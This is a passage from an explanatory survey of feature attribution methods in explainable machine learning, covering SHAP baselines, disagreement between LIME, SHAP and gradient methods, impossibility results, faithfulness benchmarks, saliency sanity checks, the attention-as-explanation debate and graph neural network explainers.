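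The three choices are independent, so researchers can combine them freely. Covert and colleagues tested 80 combinations, 68 of them new. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict from 12 facts about a person whether they earned more than $50,000, then compared 30 kinds of explanation for 256 people. Replacing a feature with a fixed default value, or with a value drawn evenly from its whole range, gave very different scores from the other removal methods. Drawing values from the data gave scores fairly close to those from methods that approximate conditioning. Covert and colleagues suspect that the features in this dataset depended on each other only weakly, or that the model had not learned the dependence. The choice between drawing from the data and conditioning may therefore matter much less for some real models than in the copied-feature example, though we can't tell from one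 dataset how many.

Covert and colleagues favour removing features by conditioning, because it is the only option consistent with the ordinary rules of probability and because it lets them interpret the scores as amounts of information. They concede, however, that conditioning can make features the model doesn't use look important, and that independent draws may suit someone who wants to know how the model calculates its output. They decline to name one model behaviour as the right one to examine. The user must still make all three choices, though they are now explicit. The shorter paper leaves open whether theory could justify a particular option for each.

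Approximations can blur these categories further. Tree SHAP, a fast version for models made of decision trees, can fill in absent features using the proportions of training data that went down each branch. Covert and colleagues call this a rough approximation to conditioning. But in the copied-feature example, a tree that splits only on x₁ stores nothing about x₂, so Tree SHAP would give x₁ 0.5 and x₂ 0, the same as independent draws.

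### New foundations

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) conclude that three common axioms are too restrictive. The axioms require that scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline, that a feature with no effect on the model score zero, and that the scores for a sum of models equal the sum of the models' scores. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that, for a smooth model, any method satisfying all three gives each feature a score of roughly the model's slope for that feature times the feature's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also meets a stability condition, the remainder has an upper limit that shrinks as the model gets closer to linear.

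That conclusion seems too strong for models that are far from linear, where the remainder can be large. In the multiplication example, the axioms still allow very different attributions. From the same baseline, the straight route gives 0.5 and 0.5, the one-feature-at-a-time route gives 0 and 1, and both satisfy all three axioms.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only the third axiom and build attributions from simple parts. They start with a toy model that outputs 1 inside a box-shaped region of possible inputs and 0 everywhere else, and the user decides how to score the features of such a model. Any continuous model is approximately a sum of many small boxes, each multiplied by the model's output there, so its scores are the corresponding sum. As the boxes shrink, the sum becomes an integral:

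φⱼ(x, f) = ∫ f(y) dμⱼ,ₓ(y)

μⱼ,ₓ is a measure, which sets how much each region of possible inputs counts towards the score of feature j at input x. Choosing an attribution method then means choosing these measures. One choice gives partial dependence, an older technique that fixes one feature and averages the output over the others. Other choices give the average output after conditioning on one feature, or after drawing the other features independently.

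The construction is very general, but it excludes integrated gradients. It requires two models with nearly equal outputs everywhere to get nearly equal scores, which integrated gradients don't guarantee because the models' slopes can still be very different. Users must also still choose between conditioning and independent draws, now as a choice of measure. In the copied-feature example, a measure based on conditioning gives both features a score of 1, while one based on independent draws gives 1 and 0.5. Neither pair adds up to 0.5, the total of the Shapley scores, and x₂ gets a positive score even under independent draws because the framework no longer requires unused features to score zero. Taimeskhanov and Garreau look for a way to choose the best measure, but their test needs a model whose correct attribution is already known.

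In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, Li and Ting (2025) argue that researchers had never formally defined the problem of feature attribution, and propose that an attribution is valid only if the data distribution supports it. An explanation must use the dataset as it is, without artificial inputs. Ordinary LIME, which invents altered copies of cases, and the practical version of SHAP, which mixes values from different cases, both fail this test. A LIME variant that uses real neighbouring cases passes, as does the version of SHAP that retrains a model for every subset of features. The definition therefore relates methods mainly by sorting them into valid and invalid. Li and Ting acknowledge that the failing methods have a different aim, to understand the model across all possible inputs, but they think that aim has limited practical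 use.

Li and Ting's own method, DFAX, scores a feature by how typical its value is of cases that the model puts in the same class, minus how typical it is of cases in the other classes. It ranked first or second on nine of the ten datasets tested. One of the tests restores features in order of their scores and measures how quickly the model's confidence recovers. DFAX averaged 0.77 on this test, the best earlier method 0.66, and SHAP 0.55, slightly below a random ordering. The test fills in missing features with random values, which is not allowed in an explanation under the definition. Li and Ting defend this as a way to evaluate explanations, not to build them, but the evidence for DFAX still depends on the model's response to artificial inputs.

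DFAX also has limitations because it scores one feature at a time. It gives x₁ and its copy the same score, so a user can't tell which one the model uses. A DFAX explanation can respect the data distribution and still miss how a model combines its inputs. Suppose a model puts a case in class A when exactly one of two independent coin flips lands heads, and in class B otherwise. Each coin lands heads equally often in both classes, so DFAX would give both coins zero, although together they determine the class. Shapley values would give each coin 0.25 for a case in class A.

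### Five choices and a checklist

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey hold that every attribution method makes assumptions. They sort these assumptions into five choices and don't try to find the correct formula.

| Choice | Question it settles | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does the model output when a feature is absent? | SHAP and its variants |
| Reference | What is the input compared with? | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
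| Path | Which route leads from the reference to the input? | Integrated gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | Which quantity passes back through the network? | Layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT |

This scheme includes both backward-passing methods and methods that remove features, which Covert and colleagues had not brought together. It also specifies when two methods are equivalent. For example, one common version of layer-wise relevance propagation reduces to multiplying each input by the model's slope, but only in certain networks without bias terms (constants added inside each layer) and with the same rule applied at every layer. Readers can then check whether these conditions hold for their own model.

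A ten-item checklist sets out what researchers could report under the scheme. The first items cover the model and the exact output being explained, what counts as a feature, the baseline, the value function or perturbation distribution, and the path or sampling procedure. The rest cover the axioms the method satisfies, its approximation error, whether the scores change when the model or its training labels are randomised, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known failure modes. In an illustrative report on a credit-risk model with 14 features, Sarpong and Commey specify independent draws from 1,000 reference cases and warn that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated. A reader of that report would know which of the two copied-feature answers to expect.

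The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard, and the user still has to decide which question to ask. Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy is careful, but its table of axioms omits an assumption. The table marks exact Shapley values as always giving zero to a feature the model does not use. This is true with independent draws, but conditioning on known features gives x₂, the unused copy, 0.25. The original Shapley axiom requires zero only for a feature that never changes the value function, and x₂ does change it under conditioning.

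They also propose that a measured disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods made the same choices. This is a sensible warning against treating every difference as an error, but it goes slightly too far. A user who knows that one calculation gave the copy, x₂, a value of 0 and the other gave it 0.25 learns that the model ignores x₂ and that x₂ still predicts the model's output. Neither calculation shows both facts by itself.

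## How users handle attribution methods that disagree

SHAP's formulas can explain why the bank's two rankings for Alice differ, but the bank's staff still have to choose which one to use. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) studies how often people face this choice and how they make it.

### What counts as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, all regular users of methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

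Users compared the five to ten features with the largest scores, and saw a disagreement if the methods picked different features, put them in a different order or gave them opposite signs. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Sixteen also checked the order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score. Users did not count a difference in the scores themselves as a disagreement. All but one thought that scores from different methods were not comparable, since LIME gives the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP gives shares of an output.

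Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method ranks Alice's top three features as income, age, debt, another ranks them as income, debt, age, and the two agree on every sign except the one for debt.

| Measure | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that appear in both lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
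| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 1/3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 2/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |

Rank agreement is a strict measure. If one method moves the last feature on a list to the top, every other feature moves down one place and rank agreement falls to zero, even though the lists contain the same features in nearly the same order.

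### How much six methods disagreed

The comparison covered LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input and integrated gradients. A gradient is the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature. The plain gradient method uses the slope at the input, SmoothGrad averages the slope over slightly noisy copies of the input, and Gradient × Input multiplies the slope at the input by the feature's value.

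Krishna and colleagues applied these methods to four datasets. COMPAS has seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants and labels each defendant as at high or low risk of reoffending. German Credit has 20 facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants. The other two were a set of news sentences and a set of photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression and decision trees to neural networks.

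On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has more features to rank.

Feature agreement looked better on COMPAS partly because each list contained five of only seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, and random lists would share 71% of their features on average.

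For the news sentences, rank agreement on the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement over more than 90% of the top features, which overstates the conflict because two methods count as disagreeing on a word even if they rank it one place apart. The plain gradient and Gradient × Input, for example, shared 61% of their top words. For the photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored whole regions of each image or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored regions, produced rankings with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.001 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

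### How people chose

In a separate online study, 25 people (24 according to the paper's introduction), about half from universities and half from companies, each saw five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS neural network. In 68% of cases, they judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers chose the defendant for whom each pair of methods gave the best-correlated rankings, so explanations may disagree more in typical cases.

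When participants saw a disagreement, they answered "it depends" 38% of the time and otherwise chose one of the two explanations. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in only 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as better theory or a more recent paper. In another third, they said that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model, and a fit with intuition shows only that an explanation is plausible.

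Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two would use a measure such as faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% used arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do, which is 12 of these 14 people. The result is still consistent with the later survey in *Position*, where respondents chose methods mainly for ease of use and popularity.

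### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer both a reason for the disagreements and a rule for choosing. They show that eight methods all fit a simple model, here a linear one, to the original model around one input:

g* = argmin over g of E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

Here f is the original model, x₀ is the input, and ξ is a random change to x₀. The loss ℓ measures the mismatch between f and a simple model g on the changed input. The simple model with the smallest average mismatch is g*, and its weights are the attribution scores. The methods differ only in the loss and in which changed inputs they consider, called the neighbourhood.

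| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME (a LIME variant) | Input plus random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus random noise | Slopes |
| Plain gradient | Input plus vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Whole input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × Input | Whole input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Random features set to zero, with closer copies weighted more | Outputs |
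| Kernel SHAP | Random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Outputs |

This accounts for the pattern on COMPAS. Take the linear model f = 3x₁ + x₂ and the input (1, 5). The three methods that add noise return the weights, 3 and 1, so x₁ ranks first. The other five return each weight times the feature's value, 3 and 5, so x₂ ranks first. Both answers are correct. The weights show how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly, and the products show how much each feature adds to the output compared with a value of zero.

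Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If an explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is always another where its error is at least the gap between f and the simple models, which is the best simple model's largest error over all inputs. They prove this by finding an input where the explanation's error is this large and building a neighbourhood that contains it. That neighbourhood might not interest anyone, so the theorem rules out a method that is best for every purpose, but not one that is best for Alice's question. If f is linear, the gap is zero and the theorem rules out nothing.

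Their rule is to choose a method that recovers the original model whenever that model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. For continuous data, the rule favours the three methods that add noise. For features that are either present or absent, it favours LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion. None of the eight methods suits other discrete features, such as a count of previous loans.

The rule is useful, but less so than it seems. Lending data usually mixes all these kinds of feature, and Han and colleagues leave users to choose the neighbourhood within each group. The rule also prescribes weights for continuous data, but someone who wants to know how much income contributed to Alice's score may prefer the products.

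### When attributions are no better than guessing

Suppose Alice wants to know whether a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than random guessing for questions like this. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up the way SHAP's do. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

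Two models with income as their only feature give a 30% chance of approval at the baseline income of $20,000 and a 50% chance at Alice's income of $60,000. Any complete method must give income a score of 20 points in both. But at $60,000, the chance of approval could still be rising in one model, while in the other it has peaked and started to fall. The score depends on the model's behaviour at the baseline, far from Alice's income, and she can't tell from it whether earning slightly more would raise or lower her chance.

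The general theorem requires a feature that varies continuously around Alice's value, and a baseline that includes cases outside the range of changes she is considering. The possible models must also be varied enough to combine any behaviour near Alice with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, as reasonably large neural networks can. Under these conditions, any test that uses only the attribution satisfies

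specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the test is meant to detect that extra income hurts, sensitivity is the chance of a positive result when extra income does hurt, and specificity is the chance of a negative result when it doesn't. Both are worst-case values over all the possible models. A coin flip scores 0.5 on each, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem therefore shows only that good performance isn't guaranteed, and SHAP might still do well on the models that training tends to produce. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict how the output would change if a feature were raised or lowered slightly, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much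 better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image tests concerned single pixels, so they are weak evidence about attributions to whole regions.

Despite this result, all these methods identify a linear model's behaviour correctly, and the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. A user can also skip attribution and run the model many times with different input values. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if a model's output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs could test whether it is sensitive to any of ten pixels, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. For Alice's income alone, a few runs at different incomes might be enough.

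Extra assumptions about the model help too. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that common local explanations reveal nothing new about an arbitrary model, but become informative if the user knows that the model is simple or robust. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) identifies a separate obstacle, giving a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

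### Whether better tests settle the conflict

The two participants who would have turned to a measure of faithfulness have many to choose from. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review by Dembinsky and colleagues that identified more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations. But Sarpong and Commey describe work by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, and the method that scored best on one often scored worst on another.

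Most tests of attribution methods change some features and measure the effect on the output, so they involve the same choices about how to change features as the methods themselves. Han and colleagues changed the lowest-ranked features in each explanation, which should have little effect on the output. When they set those features to zero, the methods that zero or scale features did best, but when they added noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

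*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in the deletion test, which replaces the highest-ranked pixels step by step and measures how fast the model's output falls. In a comparison of more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs, the methods' ranking changed with the replacement used. The paper also proved that for a linear model, replacing pixels with zeros makes Gradient × Input and integrated gradients optimal, while adding uniform noise makes the plain gradient and SmoothGrad optimal. The reverse test, insertion, restores pixels to a blank image and gives steadier rankings. However, 80% of the insertion score comes from images very unlike the training data, so this steadiness may have little to do with faithfulness.

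Tests can also conflict because they check different claims. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of refusing applicants with both a low income and high debt. For all other applicants, the chance is 60% if their credit score is poor and 10% if it is not. Alice has a low income, high debt and a poor credit score. One explanation names her credit score and another names her debt.

| | Credit score | Debt |
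|---|---|---|
| Refusal probability with only this problem | 60% | 10% |
| Refusal probability with this problem removed | 90% | 60% |

A sufficiency test and a comprehensiveness test rank the two explanations differently, and neither result is a mistake. The sufficiency test keeps only the named feature, and credit score ranks higher because it preserves more of the 90%. The comprehensiveness test removes the named feature, and debt ranks higher because removing it causes the larger drop.

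Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that most conflicts between metrics are of this kind. They rewrite eight metrics in a common form with three parts: which changed inputs to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They think the word "faithful" leaves these choices open, because a list of features does not specify what is being claimed about the model, and that the choices therefore have to be based on the explanation's purpose.

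The main example, US lending, shows that the purpose of an explanation can narrow the choice of attribution method without settling it. The principal reasons lenders give refused applicants must accurately describe factors the lender scored. But official guidance accepts different ways of selecting these reasons, and suggests comparing the applicant either with people who narrowly passed or with all applicants. These comparisons could produce different reasons for the same applicant.

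Shanklin and colleagues make a good case, but it does not cover every conflict. Tomsett and colleagues also found that some metrics depended heavily on undocumented settings, which looks more like an unreliable test than a different claim about the model.

### Benchmarks with known answers

A more direct approach is to build a case where the correct attribution is known. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues start from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds made of parts such as wings, beaks and tails. The true importance of a part is the drop in the model's output when the researchers remove that part. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the model is familiar with such images. The researchers turned the birds into silhouettes, then each silhouette's outline into a time series. They also built a table with three features, each with 101 possible values from 0 to 1, where a feature's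 true importance is the change in output when its value drops by one step.

They tested nine methods, though not all on every kind of data. The scores below measure overlap with the true importance, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Data | Best method | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Time series | RISE (which hides random parts of the input), 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
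| Table | Plain gradient, 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

No method performed best throughout, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take as support for the no-free-lunch theorem. But some of these differences reflect the benchmark. For tables, it used the change from one small step, which is almost the definition of a slope, so the plain gradient was bound to do well. Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients scored lower because they measured a different quantity, contributions relative to zero. Even with the correct answer known, the ranking depended on the measure. On the silhouettes, LIME had the lowest overlap but the best score (0.93, where 0.5 is chance) on a second measure, which tests how well a method separates important pixels from unimportant ones.

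The results are also hard to apply to a bank's model, because nobody can remove Alice's income as cleanly as a drawn wing, and lenders do not normally train models on applicants whose details have been removed. Kernel SHAP's failure on time series may come from treating each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues recommend using such benchmarks alongside tests in real applications. The benchmarks are probably most useful for identifying methods that fail to answer the question they are meant to answer.

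### Disagreements that are legitimate

If methods answer different questions, some disagreement is a reason to use several of them. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) distinguish necessary features from sufficient ones. Changing a necessary feature would change the decision, while keeping a sufficient feature fixed would preserve the decision whatever else changed. They argue that counterfactual explanations mostly identify necessary features, while LIME and SHAP tend to identify sufficient ones. On two datasets about income and credit, changing features ranked outside the top three reversed predictions more easily than changing any one of the top three.

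The difference between necessary and sufficient features explains only part of the disagreement. For a model that predicted hospital admissions from over 200 features, LIME ranked the patient's main complaint first, SHAP ranked demographic features first, and DiCE, a counterfactual method, ranked triage measurements first. It may explain why DiCE differed from the other two, but LIME and SHAP fall in the same category and still disagreed.

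*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Users would then see fewer contradictions, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about the model.

Leaving the disagreement unresolved also has risks. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) acknowledges that disagreement can be a source of diversity, but warns that it confuses users and lets a dishonest provider pick whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look reasonable. A bank is less able to do this if it chooses its question, method and baseline before seeing Alice's results.

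## Saliency maps, attention weights and graph explainers

In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) compares how researchers working with images, text and graphs have tested their own methods for scoring inputs, and argues that all three fields went through the same stages. Researchers first introduce a method and show that it works in a simple setting, without any guarantee that applies to a real task. Someone then tests it from a new angle and finds serious limits. Further tests give conflicting results, and users still can't tell which version of the method suits their problem.

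Chaszczewicz picked the three cases to illustrate this pattern, so they can't show how common it is. If the pattern is real, fragmentation could waste a lot of effort, because each group has to learn for itself what another group already knows. The dates and reference lists of the main papers give some evidence on whether that happened.

### Saliency maps on images

The simplest saliency map is the plain gradient, with one slope for each pixel:

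E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image and S is the model's score for a class such as "dog". These maps look noisy, so researchers developed variants that look cleaner. Besides SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, these variants include guided backpropagation, which sets negative slopes to zero as it works backwards through the network. GradCAM uses slopes at a late layer instead of at the pixels, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps. Developers judged these methods by eye. According to Chaszczewicz, the paper that introduced SmoothGrad openly did so on the grounds that nobody knew the correct map.

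In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared each resulting map with the original. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. They used a large network for photographs and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

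The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients and Gradient × Input gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised many layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps, and the scores stayed similar when signs were ignored. With signs included, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately.

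The outline survives because the background pixels in a picture of a digit are zero. Multiplying each pixel by any slope, even a random one, leaves the background at zero and the digit visible, with only the signs changed.

Adebayo and colleagues also showed that a single convolutional layer, which slides one small filter across the image, can produce outlines without any training. The slope at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern stays the same across a plain patch but changes at an edge. An edge detector, which involves no model, produced images strikingly similar to some saliency maps. Someone who sees the outline of a dog in a saliency map may therefore mistake it for evidence that the model relied on the dog.

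One weakness of the test is that its outcome depends on the images and the task, as Yona and Greenfeld (2021) found in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a photograph contains one prominent object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object. Yona and Greenfeld therefore made images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, only one of which determined the label. On these images, the trained networks' maps highlighted the relevant object and differed from the random network's maps. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test.

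So the original failure shows that guided backpropagation can't reveal a broken network in some settings, but it doesn't show that the method always ignores the weights. Passing the test is weak evidence too, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also produce a new map whenever the weights changed.

### Attention weights on text

Many language models have a component called attention, which gives each word a weight. In the models at the centre of the dispute, a recurrent network called an LSTM read the text in both directions and produced an internal state hₜ for each word t. The model then based its prediction on a weighted average of those states:

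h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₜhₜ

The attention weights α add up to 1 and look like ready-made importance scores, and many papers displayed them as a heat map over the words. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

Jain and Wallace found poor agreement between the weights and gradients on tasks that included film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge notes and question answering. The average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the class. In a simpler model, where each word's state depended on that word alone, the averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. This suggests that agreement is poor because an LSTM's state for one word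 also contains information about the others. A large weight on "waste" may therefore reflect information from elsewhere in the sentence.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights for each text 100 times, and the output often barely changed. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the model's attention was mostly on "waste", but they could move it to "was" and get essentially the same prediction. Exceptions included discharge notes that the model classed as showing diabetes. Those notes tend to contain a few telltale words, and moving attention away from those words changed the output.

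Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but not their second experiment. Jain and Wallace had separated the attention weights from the model that computes them and searched for new weights for each text. An average film review in the data has 179 words, and the search only had to preserve one number, so its success is not surprising. Nobody had shown that a trained model would ever produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can offer *an* explanation without offering the only one.

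They proposed four tests. One replaced the learned weights with equal weights, to see whether the model needed attention. On two news datasets, the F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped those datasets. On the diabetes dataset, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot between these ordinary runs, which makes the unusual weights that Jain and Wallace found less surprising.

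They also successfully trained a complete second model, the adversary, to copy the first model's outputs while attending to different words. On each of the four remaining datasets, a version of the adversary came within 0.01 of the original F1 score, while its attention differed from the original's by more than 0.4 on average, out of a maximum of about 0.69.

The remaining test gave fixed attention weights to a simpler model that saw each word in isolation, and measured how well it then predicted.

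| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simpler model more than the weights it learned itself, and the adversary's were much worse on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention captures something real about which words matter. The diabetes comparison is weaker evidence because this version of the adversary was itself a worse predictor (0.690, against 0.775 for the original). More importantly, the test shows that the weights are useful to another model, not that they are faithful to the first one. The adversary's success supports a narrower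 version of Jain and Wallace's claim, since a model can give nearly the same answers while attending to other words. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that this should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one true account of a prediction.

The exchange took six months and narrowed the disagreement. Wiegreffe and Pinter could rerun the experiments because Jain and Wallace had published their code and data. Each pair thanked the other for comments.

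Later papers questioned these measurements and then the use of attention as explanation. Mohankumar et al. (2020) point out in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* that the rank correlation includes the many unimportant words at the bottom of each list, whose order is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged this, but doubted that it explained their result because gradients still agreed well with the effect of deleting words. Neely et al. (2021) found in *Order in the Court* that attribution methods generally agree little with one another, which makes agreement a doubtful test of any one of them. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) ask why researchers want explanations from attention when saliency methods exist for that purpose. They also note that the debate mostly concerned small LSTM classifiers with a single attention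 mechanism, unlike the transformers used in modern language models.

### Explaining predictions on graphs

A graph neural network makes predictions about things joined by links, such as atoms in a molecule or, in the bank's case, accounts that pay each other. Each node repeatedly collects messages from its neighbours and updates its internal state. After three rounds, a prediction about one account can depend on any account up to three links away, so an explanation has to identify the relevant connections as well as the relevant features.

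Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced a general method for this. GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the graph, G, that carries as much information as possible about the prediction Y:

maximise H(Y) − H(Y | G)

H measures uncertainty. The first term is fixed for a trained network, so the aim is to find the subgraph that leaves the network least uncertain when it sees nothing else. There are far too many subgraphs to try them all. GNNExplainer instead gives every link an adjustable strength between 0 and 1. In the version Ying and colleagues use to explain why a network chose class y, it changes the strengths step by step to minimise

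−log P(y | A ⊙ σ(M))

Here, A is the table of links, M holds one adjustable number per link, and σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The symbol ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and P is the probability the network gives to y. Penalties discourage large subgraphs and link strengths that aren't close to 0 or 1. The method then drops the weak links and presents the rest as the explanation. A similar mask selects node features.

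Ying and colleagues' derivation assumes convexity, a mathematical property that neural networks lack. They acknowledge this and rely on the method working in practice. The objective also tests only whether the subgraph is sufficient for the prediction, not whether it is necessary.

Ying and colleagues measured GNNExplainer's accuracy on graphs in which they had planted the correct explanations. They attached 80 "houses" of five nodes each to a random graph of 300 nodes and trained a network to predict whether a node was at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside one. The correct explanation for a node in a house was the house. Other graphs contained planted cycles or grids. GNNExplainer found the planted links more accurately than gradients or attention did, by 17.1% on average and by 43.0% on the grids. For molecules that cause mutations, it picked out chemical groups that chemists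 already knew to be responsible. However, Ying and colleagues set the maximum size of each explanation to the size of the planted answer, which a user with a real graph wouldn't know.

### When the planted answer is wrong

Faber and colleagues (2021) challenged these tests in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. In Chaszczewicz's account, their main objection is that a planted answer describes the data, but a network may have learned to solve the task another way. If every graph contains either a house or a cycle, the network can learn to recognise houses and call everything else a cycle. No part of the graph then explains the answer "cycle", and an explainer that doesn't highlight the cycle is right. A network may also need only part of a planted shape. In other cases, a trivial rule such as "pick the nearest neighbours" may find the shape without examining the network.

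*DT+GNN* (2022) gives examples from a graph network built from decision trees so that people can read its rules. On a task with houses and cycles, the network learned only what a house was. On a version of Ying and colleagues' planted cycles, it recognised a cycle node from its neighbours' neighbours and ignored the rest of the cycle. An explainer that reported this correctly would score lower under the standard method. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' drawn birds avoid this problem because their correct answers come from the trained model itself.

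Faber and colleagues built three new benchmarks to avoid such traps, called infection, community and saturation. GNNExplainer had mixed results, and no method did well on all three. Comparisons since then have disagreed about which method is best:

- Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, generated graphs along the lines Faber and colleagues recommended. A method called SubgraphX did best on these, but gradient methods did best on three real datasets.
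- Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, found that simple rules for ranking nodes nearly always beat the specialised explainers on the older planted graphs. The plain gradient did best overall on ten real datasets. They drew up a guide to choosing a method, but on a new dataset the winner was a method that the guide never recommended.
- Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, tested ten explainers on eight kinds of network and six planted datasets. The best method changed with both the data and the network.

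These studies used different explainers, networks, data and measures, so their rankings don't strictly contradict each other. But they give a user little basis for choosing an explainer, which is the situation Chaszczewicz describes in her last stage.

### What each field took from the others

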